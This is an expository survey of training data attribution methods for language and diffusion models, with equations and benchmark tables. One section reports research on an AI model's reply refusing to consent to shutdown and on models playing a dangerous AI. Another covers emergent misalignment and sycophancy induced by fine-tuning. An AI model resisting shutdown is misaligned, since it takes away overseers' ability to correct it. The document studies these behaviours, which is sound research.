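In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a team from Anthropic and the University of Toronto computed influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The main obstacle was computing the product of a gradient and the inverse of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which the team used in place of the Hessian. They approximated this product with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a technique from research on faster training.

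The method exploits the fact that transformers, the networks behind these models, consist largely of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a table of weights. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weight that connects input $k$ to output $j$ is $\delta_j a_k$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ has one entry for each pair of weights, which is the average product of their gradients when the labels come from the model's own predictions:

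$$G_{jk,\,lm}=\mathbb{E}[\delta_j a_k\,\delta_l a_m]\approx\mathbb{E}[a_k a_m]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_l]$$

The approximation on the right treats the inputs and the output gradients as independent. The first average is a matrix $A$ with one row and column per input, and the second is a matrix $S$ with one of each per output. If $V$ is a gradient arranged in the same shape as the weights, multiplying it by the inverse of $G$ amounts to computing $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

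A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so $G$ has 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million. EK-FAC also treats layers as independent, so it needs only one such pair per layer.

The eigenvalue correction reduces the error from assuming independence. Suppose a layer has one weight and the data contain two equally common cases, one with $a=\delta=1$ and the other with $a=\delta=2$. The true average of $\delta^2a^2$ is $(1+16)/2=8.5$, but multiplying the separate averages gives $2.5\times2.5=6.25$. EK-FAC takes only the main directions of curvature from $A$ and $S$ and measures the average squared gradient along each direction from the data, so it gets 8.5. For the larger layer, these averages add another 17 million numbers. The correction is particularly useful for text, because the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens, and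 the gradients of neighbouring tokens are often related.

The researchers compared the estimates with the PBRF in several small networks and in a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method that Koh and Liang had used, and both were more accurate than plain products of gradients. With several queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster, because the iterative method starts again for each query. EK-FAC saves this time by using the structure of linear layers. Most neural networks have such layers, so EK-FAC is much less specialised than an estimator for boosted trees.

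With this obstacle gone, most of the remaining compute went to calculating a gradient for every training passage. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, and a simple implementation would repeat the calculation for each query. The team compressed the query gradients so that hundreds would fit in memory, then compared each passage with all of them at once. For some queries, they searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most words with the query, although this could miss passages related only by meaning.

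### Case studies of models with up to 52 billion parameters

One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about unrelated topics such as colonial bishops and Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which the crew of a spaceship talk to a computer called Hal before leaving it behind. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. Across many queries, the influential passages for larger models tended to share a theme with the query instead of particular words.

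No single passage had much influence on a reply. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding one copy of a passage to the training data multiplies the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores the researchers plotted, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

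Ordinary replies produced no matching training passages, which could have meant that the method was unable to detect copying. To check, the team tested it on six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address. The top-ranked training passages always contained the same text. The researchers therefore think it unlikely that the assistant usually copies its training data directly.

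They also tested invented training sentences, including ones about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the fictional Republic of Astrobia. For a query that asks for the president's name, sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence. Reversing the order greatly reduced their influence. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The pattern was the same for a query that translates English into Mandarin. One training passage scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, while the Mandarin text by itself scored 0.020.

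A possible explanation is that a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has read and its upper layers work out the next word. Learning to predict "Zorald Pfaff" would then change different parameters from learning what follows that name. But these experiments measured influence scores and did not train the model on the sentences. Influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, so they could miss a slower process by which a model learns the relation in both directions.

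The case studies generally have the same limitation. They identify plausible sources, but nobody retrained the models without those passages. The team searched only part of the corpus and counted only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out attention. The replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained. The case studies can therefore suggest how pretraining made a reply possible, but not why fine-tuning led the assistant to give it.

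This matters most for the replies in which the assistant plays a dangerous AI. For two of these replies, the passages that most influenced the largest model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which suggests imitation. The researchers call this only weak evidence against planning, because if a model had learned to plan from a very large number of examples, each one might have too little influence to reach the top of the list.

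### Why DataInf suits low-rank fine-tuning

DataInf takes another shortcut, which works best when each layer has few trainable parameters. It approximates curvature by the average product of the training gradients $g_i$ with themselves, plus damping $\lambda$. It then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_i\Big(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big)$$

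The last step uses the Sherman–Morrison identity, which also gives the leave-one-out formula for linear models. Multiplying the result by a query's gradient takes only dot products between gradients, so DataInf never builds or inverts a curvature matrix.

Swapping the order of averaging and inversion can cause a large error. With one parameter, training gradients of 1 and 3, and damping of 1, the exact inverse is $1/(5+1)$, or 0.17, while DataInf averages $1/2$ and $1/10$ to get 0.30. The general bound on this error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer.

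LoRA trains few parameters per layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it freezes the 17 million weights and trains two narrow matrices, each with about 33,000 entries at rank 8, a typical setting. DataInf can treat each matrix as a separate layer, so it needs far less computation and has a far lower error bound than it would for full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning poses other difficulties that a fast inverse doesn't remove. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* points out that fine-tuning has many possible solutions, and that the one a model reaches depends heavily on the optimiser and on what the model learned in pretraining. Current influence functions don't represent either of these factors.

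### Tracing facts to the text that states them

In case studies, readers must judge for themselves whether a passage is relevant. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built a test with known answers. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. They kept only queries that the model answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards, then tested whether each method could find the sentences that stated the fact.

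The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. It scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The two methods compared with it were TracIn, using unit-length gradients adjusted for the optimiser, and the similarity of the model's internal representations of two texts.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. It is 1 if that sentence always comes first and 0.5 if that sentence always comes second. The table also gives recall, the share of all correct sentences that appear in the top ten. Where the researchers tested both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, the table shows the better result.

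| Method | MRR, real facts | Recall, real facts | MRR, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 | 0.877 |
| TracIn | 0.624 | 0.575 | 1.000 |
| Similar representations | 0.643 | 0.579 | 0.996 |
| TracIn and representations combined | 0.677 | 0.617 | 1.000 |

For real facts, BM25 was clearly better at ranking a correct sentence first, although the combined method had slightly higher recall. One difficulty for TracIn is that the model had probably seen many of these facts during pretraining. Even if its answer was still wrong, it may have needed only a little more training to correct it, which leaves a weak signal in the gradients. TracIn did in fact do better with checkpoints from pretraining than from fine-tuning.

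The invented facts removed this problem. They were about 5,000 made-up entities. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and this also reduced word overlap. TracIn then ranked a correct sentence first every time, and 99.5 per cent of its top ten sentences were correct, compared with 52 per cent for BM25.

To save compute, Akyürek and colleagues scored only a small set of candidates for each query: all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 and 200 others. BM25's results are therefore the same as for the full dataset, while those of the other methods could only get worse with more candidates. BM25 would thus still outperform them on real facts if the full dataset were scored, but TracIn's perfect score on invented facts may be too high.

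When *FASTTRACK* (2024) paraphrased the queries for the real facts, BM25's precision and recall both fell sharply. BM25 can also return a sentence that contradicts the query, since contradictory sentences often share most of their words. TracIn missed sentences that supported the right fact but came from a differently constructed question.

### Text that states a fact and text that changes the model

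A text that states a fact may not be the one that taught it to the model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether a text states a fact and whether it taught the model that fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, a collection of web text, and searched all 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts.

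Their estimator, TrackStar, turns the gradient of each passage or query $z$ into a shorter vector and compares the directions of the vectors:

$$\phi(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z;\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad I(z_i,q)=\frac{\phi(z_i)\cdot\phi(q)}{\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(q)\rVert}$$

$V$ is the optimiser's estimate of the average squared gradient for each parameter, so dividing by $\sqrt V$ stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ approximates curvature. TrackStar estimates $R$ partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever they have in common, such as the wording "is located in the following country".

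Chang and colleagues measured influence by taking the fully trained model, training it for one more step on a retrieved passage, and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each query. They measured source-finding by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), using a second language model to judge whether a passage states the fact. The second model misjudged one passage in eight.

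| Method | MRR | A correct source in the top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient products | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| The same, at unit length | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but much worse at finding text that changes the model. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, those TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer by 0.90 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent for those labelled as stating the fact. BM25's failure to find some of the sentences that state the fact therefore can't explain TrackStar's advantage in changing the model.

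The extra training step somewhat favours gradient methods, because they predict the effect of exactly this kind of step from the final parameters. It also can't show which passages mattered earlier in training. If the model learned a common fact long ago, training on another statement of it will hardly change the model. The test therefore measures the effect of adding a passage to the finished model's training, which can differ from the effect of leaving the passage out of the training data from the start.

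Even so, the low score for plain gradient products is surprising. In theory, they should best predict the effect of one training step, because they favour any passage that lowers the query's loss, including one with a large effect on everything. But they mostly picked long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Dividing each gradient by its magnitude increased the average change in probability almost fiftyfold. Chang and colleagues conclude that the division removes noise as well as favouring specific passages over general ones.

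Success on a small set of candidates was also a poor predictor of success in a full search. In their version of the earlier test, with 300 distractors for each query, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401. When it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001. The causes included the lack of normalisation and TRAK's choice of output function for text.

Many of the passages TrackStar selects make sense as choices even though they don't contain the fact in the query. For the query that an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The name may help the model predict the country. About 62 per cent of the selected passages contained at least part of the correct answer, which could make the model more likely to give that answer to any similar question. Others were noise, such as the top passage for the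 founding of Cadillac in Detroit, which described a podcast about comics.

The gap between the two tasks narrowed as models improved. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training, so stronger models seem to rely more on text that actually states a fact. BM25 is still the better choice for checking whether the training data supports a claim, though, and it needs no gradients, while TrackStar's index of C4 took up 87 terabytes.

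### The dispute over fine-tuned language models

The 2024 paper *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* concluded that they mostly don't. It attributed its poor results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, it argued that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, a better approximation to the inverse Hessian would not be enough to make influence functions work.

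Vitel and Chhabra replied that averaging scores over all layers had hidden useful information. The TrackStar results suggest a similar problem, since the same gradients went from nearly useless to fairly informative once they were scaled to unit length. Both findings show that the failure of one version of a gradient method is weak evidence about the others, though they don't show that the original experiments would succeed with better settings.

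In response to the objection about behaviour, one group of researchers trains a model to directly predict the results of retraining. Another keeps the influence function but replaces the loss on a particular reply with a measure of the behaviour.

### AirRep, an encoder trained to predict influence

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, which starts from GTE-Small, a text encoder with 30 million parameters that turns a text into 384 numbers. Ordinary encoders place texts with similar meanings close together, whereas AirRep learns to place a training example close to the queries it helps a model answer.

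AirRep's training data came from fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B about 10,000 times, each time on a different subset of 1,000 examples, and measuring the loss on held-out queries. AirRep then learned to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss. Training excluded pairs with almost equal losses, because chance could have decided their order.

AirRep also scores groups in a different way from most estimators. With $e_q$ and $e_i$ as the vectors for the query and a training example, its score for a subset $S$ is

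$$f(q,S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,e_q\cdot e_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|e_q\cdot e_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|e_q\cdot e_j|}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are largest for the examples most closely related to the query. If one of ten examples has a dot product of 3 with the query and the others have 0, that example gets a weight of 0.69 and the subset scores 2.07, compared with 0.3 for a plain average.

The table shows linear datamodeling scores (LDS) on four instruction-and-reply datasets, all computed by retraining Qwen2.5-0.5B. LoGra is an influence function that uses projected gradients, and LESS uses gradients of LoRA's parameters, adjusted for the optimiser.

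| Method | Average | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.262 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |
| LoGra, largest version | 0.185 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| LESS | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 |
| TracIn | 0.113 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| GTE-Small, before training | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |

AirRep was about 80 times faster than LoGra and needed about a fiftieth of the storage. Its accuracy was far higher on Alpaca and SafeRLHF but almost the same on FLAN and Tulu. Much of its lead comes from how it combines examples. With plain averaging, its average LDS was 0.198, only slightly above LoGra's. Adding similar weights to LoGra's scores helped very little, so the encoder and the weights have to be trained together.

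These results support the conjecture better than those for TracIn-WE, since AirRep is built for text and beat gradient methods that apply to many kinds of network. But the speed comparison leaves out the 10,000 fine-tuning runs. Sun and colleagues calculated when a newly trained AirRep would make up for the GPU time spent on this kind of preparation, using a version with less training data. Its total GPU time equalled LoGra's after about 475,000 examples, at 5.6 hours. With 24 hours, it could process over 100 million examples, compared with about 2 million for LoGra. This calculation used a smaller version of LoGra with an average LDS of 0.138, so matching the best version would take longer.

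AirRep transferred fairly well. The encoder trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as the best gradient methods on larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 7 billion parameters. It also worked on datasets it had not seen. However, its top-ranked example had the same safety label as the query only 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the encoder it started from. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because its training conversations contained no harmful content.

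The tests did not cover other model families or pretraining. A reused encoder gives the same scores for every target model, so those scores can't explain why two models trained on the same data behave differently.

### Influence on a concept

When the query is a single violent reply, an influence function may pick out training examples that share its incidental wording rather than its violence. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the network. They represent a trait such as "evil" as a direction $v$ in one layer's activations. They then use the gradient of $v\cdot a(q)$, where $a(q)$ is that layer's activation on the query, instead of the gradient of the query's loss. The rest of the influence function stays the same, including the EK-FAC approximation.

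They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Each of four datasets was half benign and half bad. They ranked the training examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again and had another language model rate how evil its replies were, from 0 to 100.

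Concept Influence separated the examples better than an ordinary influence function on all four datasets. A small share of the data often had most of the effect. Training on the full set of insecure code gave the model an evil score of about 1, while training on the highest-ranked examples alone gave a score about ten times as high. Results were largely similar for Llama 3.1 8B and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

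The method is no faster than the one it modifies. The large gains in speed come from two simpler scores, which Kowal and colleagues derive by dropping the Hessian and then the gradients with respect to the parameters. Projection difference compares the training reply $y$ with the reply $y'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt $x$:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Vector filter keeps only the first term, so it doesn't have to generate a reply. If both replies have a value of 5 along the direction, vector filter gives the example a score of 5, while projection difference gives it 0 because the example teaches the model nothing new about the trait.

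| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The figures for the last two methods exclude the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian. Vector filter worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice and evil replies. When the bad data was mistakes in school mathematics, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Concept Influence still worked there, so the slower calculation is worthwhile when the link between the data and the behaviour is indirect.

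On a real collection of conversations, the simplest method, the vector filter, did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a scale of 100. Concept Influence did slightly worse than an ordinary influence function when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10 per cent.

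Unlike AirRep, Concept Influence depends on the model, so each new model needs its own direction for each concept. It also can't trace a behaviour for which nobody has found a suitable direction.

### Using attribution to choose pretraining data

TrackStar showed that a gradient method can search an entire pretraining corpus. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that the results can also improve the next model, provided that researchers use attribution to discover general properties of useful data. A ranking of documents applies to the run that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking could help select data for other models and corpora. The paper reports no new experiments.

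Its argument starts from the difference between the effect data has already had and the effect more of it would have. A set of simple arithmetic problems might be essential early in training but useless once the model can solve them. Harder problems might have had little influence so far because the model couldn't yet learn from them. Giving more weight to the most influential past examples could therefore waste training on things the model can already do.

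In an experiment on toxic language, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to score the training documents of a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential 10 per cent reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by 21 per cent.

Whole documents were too coarse a unit because their scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues corrected for these function words and odd tokens, and penalised only about 2 per cent of tokens during pretraining. Toxicity then fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. The tokens chosen with the smallest model also worked for the larger ones, so developers don't need to repeat the influence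 calculation at full size.

All these models learned from the same text, however, so the experiment shows transfer between model sizes but not to new data. It also doesn't show that EK-FAC was worth the compute, since a simple classifier might find toxic tokens with much less. Matlin and colleagues propose a comparison that would settle this. It would test criteria discovered through attribution against classifiers and perplexity filters on a new corpus, with the same total compute for each, including the compute used for discovery. They accept that their position fails if the attribution-based criteria don't win.

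## Experiments on image generators, graphs, time series and recommenders

Researchers working on image generators have mostly disagreed about which quantity to differentiate, whereas the dispute over text classifiers was about which layer's gradients to use. The most successful early choice of quantity had no theoretical justification. Graphs and time series raise a different problem because their training examples are not separate from one another. The structure of recommender systems makes some influence scores very quick to compute.

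### What differs in a diffusion model

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Training takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$, often from 1 to 1,000, and mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0, so the image fades into noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Its loss on an image is the average squared error over noise levels and random draws:

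$$L(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

An accurate gradient for one image takes many passes through a diffusion model, at different noise levels. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that TRAK's linear datamodeling score (LDS) on generated images rose from 0.05 with 10 noise levels to 0.15 with 1,000.

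The query is usually a generated image, which has no label, so TRAK's formula for classifiers needs a replacement for the probability of the correct class. The natural replacement is the probability that the model generates the image. Because this is hard to calculate, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, consider three substitutes: the loss on the image, a lower bound on the log-probability, and the probability of the sequence of steps that produced the image. The lower bound uses the same errors as the loss but weights the noise levels differently. Most LDS experiments measure the loss.

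### D-TRAK

Zheng and colleagues first applied TRAK with the gradient of the training loss, the obvious choice. They then tried other functions and found, by chance as they describe it, that several worked much better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the squared size of the network's output, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$. This function doesn't compare the output with the actual noise, so it doesn't measure prediction accuracy.

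The table shows LDS on generated images, with 100 noise levels for the gradient methods. CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and the ArtBench sets contain paintings. For CIFAR, Zheng and colleagues trained a 35.7-million-parameter network from scratch. For ArtBench, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, with LoRA.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
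|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| TRAK | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| RelatIF | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.196 |
| TracIn | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.066 |

D-TRAK with 10 noise levels was also more accurate than TRAK with 100 on all four datasets, using a tenth of the gradient calculations.

D-TRAK also did better than TRAK in a deletion test. For each of 60 generated images, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same starting noise. On CIFAR-2, the median CLIP similarity between the old and new images was 0.88 with D-TRAK and 0.94 with TRAK (lower means a larger change). On ArtBench-2, the figures were 0.77 and 0.84.

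Part of this lead comes from comparing D-TRAK with a poorly tuned TRAK. The comparison used the final model for both methods, but only D-TRAK works best at the end of training. With its best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels, TRAK achieved an LDS on ArtBench-2 comparable to D-TRAK's. Zheng and colleagues reply that computing this many gradients per image is unrealistic, and that finding the best checkpoint takes much more computation. Both points favour D-TRAK in practice, but they don't show that its gradient is inherently more informative.

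### Possible explanations

The two gradients differ by a single term:

$$\nabla L=\mathbb{E}\big[2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta\big],\qquad \nabla\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta\big]$$

The gradient of the loss multiplies $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, which describes how the output changes with the parameters, by the prediction error, while D-TRAK multiplies it by the prediction itself. If the noise in one pixel is 1 and the network predicts 0.95, the multiplier is −0.05 for the loss and 0.95 for D-TRAK. Zheng and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK preserves more of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$.

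They also tried a range of multipliers, $\eta\epsilon_\theta-(1-\eta)\epsilon$, where $\eta=0.5$ gives TRAK and $\eta=1$ gives D-TRAK. The LDS was lowest for TRAK and rose as $\eta$ moved away from 0.5 in either direction, as one would expect if the small prediction error is the problem. When the network predicts well, $\epsilon_\theta\approx\epsilon$ and the multiplier is about $(2\eta-1)\epsilon$, which vanishes only at $\eta=0.5$. TRAK's difficulty would then be related to the low-loss penalty.

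In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) give another explanation. They argue that attribution should compare the outputs of the original and retrained models directly, whereas the loss compares each model's output with the true noise. Suppose the true noise in one pixel is 1, the original model predicts 0 and the retrained model predicts 2. The loss is 1 for both models, but the squared output, which D-TRAK uses, rises from 0 to 4. If the prediction instead moves from 1 to −1, the squared output stays at 1 even though the prediction has changed. Their method, DAS, estimates the squared difference between the two outputs, which is 4 in both examples. They report a higher LDS for DAS than for D-TRAK.

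### A curvature-based alternative

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the gradient of the loss and improved the influence function's estimate of curvature. TRAK and D-TRAK estimate curvature from products of loss gradients, compressed by random projection. Their method, K-FAC Influence, instead uses the Gauss–Newton matrix and approximates it with EK-FAC, as the Anthropic and Toronto team did for language models. This matrix doesn't depend on the true noise, so D-TRAK's substitution would leave it unchanged.

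The method used to compress language-model gradients did not carry over to diffusion models. It relies on the simple structure that the gradient for a passage of text has within each layer, and a diffusion gradient loses that structure because it averages over many noise draws. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead stored each number in the gradient with 8 bits, which left the ranking of training images almost unchanged.

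K-FAC Influence had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting. When K-FAC Influence used the gradient of the query's loss, it also had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in every setting. In deletion tests on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, removing the 2 or 10 per cent of images that it ranked highest raised the loss on the generated image more than removing the other methods' top-ranked images.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the methods fairly, reporting each one's LDS both with default damping and with the best value from a search. TRAK and D-TRAK often failed when damping was too small, while K-FAC Influence worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value, which is a practical advantage because finding the best value requires retraining. In its diffusion experiments, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) similarly tries five settings from 0.005 to 50 for every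 method except TracIn.

The extra accuracy takes more computation. This table shows the total hours on one GPU to score the training set for 200 queries.

| Dataset | K-FAC Influence | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.8 | 15.4 |
| ArtBench | 51.8 | 24.2 |

On CIFAR-10, 35 of the 41 hours went on estimating curvature, which does not have to be repeated for new queries.

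K-FAC Influence also gave two puzzling results. It predicted changes in the lower bound on log-probability better with the gradient of the loss than with the gradient of the bound itself. And the gradient at a high noise level often predicted changes in the loss at a lower noise level better than the gradient at that lower level did.

To check whether large deletions were the cause, Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-2, halving the weight of the chosen images instead of removing them. The method completely failed to predict changes at noise levels up to 200, even with the correct gradient, and gradients from higher noise levels gave predictions with the wrong sign.

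The predicted changes were also wrong in size and often in direction. The method predicted that removing half the data would lower the loss on a generated image about as often as it would raise it, but the loss nearly always rose in the retrained models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find important training images, but that uses that need accurate numbers, such as copyright disputes, require better methods.

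Better methods may not be enough to measure the influence of individual images in large datasets. With enough training images, the probability of generating a given image was almost the same whichever half of the data was removed, which leaves very little individual influence to measure.

### Image patches and shared noise

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, score training images without using the model at all. Their method, NDA, starts from a known result. If a network minimised the diffusion loss perfectly on a finite training set, each denoising step would move towards a weighted average of the training images. The weight of image $z_i$ is proportional to

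$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the noisy image. If $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At a lower noise level, where $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the same distances give weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

Such a network could only reproduce its training images. A theory of how real networks produce new images assumes that they work on small patches and treat every position alike. NDA therefore applies the weights to patches and adds up the results, which also lets it show which part of a training image matters.

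| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| D-TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.168 |

Zhao and colleagues describe NDA as closely matching gradient methods, but the match depends on a weak setting for those methods. With 100 noise levels, D-TRAK scored 0.257 on CIFAR-2 and 0.161 on CIFAR-10. The deletion test has the same problem. NDA changed the generated images more than D-TRAK did, with a median pixel distance of 8.43 on CIFAR-2 compared with 7.68, but Zheng and colleagues had reported 8.97 for D-TRAK with 100 noise levels.

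NDA doesn't use the model, yet on CIFAR-2 it matched TRAK with 100 noise levels. Much of what these estimators detect must therefore come from similarity between images, provided that the measure of similarity reflects how diffusion models work. But NDA, like a reused AirRep encoder, can't be used to explain differences between models trained on the same data.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiments. Its estimator, TID, estimates a similar quantity to DAS but applies to more kinds of diffusion model. TID estimates curvature layer by layer, scales gradients to unit length and adds identical noise to the training image and the query.

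Liu and colleagues used a deletion test instead of the LDS. For each method, they removed together the 2 per cent of training images that it ranked highest for each query, then retrained the model and regenerated the queries from the same starting noise. The scores below show how well the size of the change distinguishes these deletions from random ones. A score of 0.5 means not at all, and 1 means perfectly.

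| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

MUCS fine-tunes the model to forget the query and checks which training images' losses change, so it needs a new round of fine-tuning for each query. TIDE is a small network trained to predict TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. It scores a query in milliseconds, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than TID, but it works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

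Liu and colleagues then changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10.

| Version of TID | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, using the sum of the network's outputs | 0.835 |
| D-TRAK's squared output | 0.814 |
| Training loss | 0.757 |
| Separate noise for the training image and query | 0.758 |
| Gradients at their original length | 0.783 |
| Gauss–Newton matrix with sampled targets | 0.792 |
| With the residual and leverage corrections | 0.838 |

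Differentiating the loss again gave the worst results. This version also scaled its gradients, so gradient length can't be the whole reason. The corrections that an exact derivation requires made almost no difference. The result for the Gauss–Newton matrix conflicts with that of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who found the matrix slightly better than the alternative TID uses, although they measured LDS and differentiated the loss.

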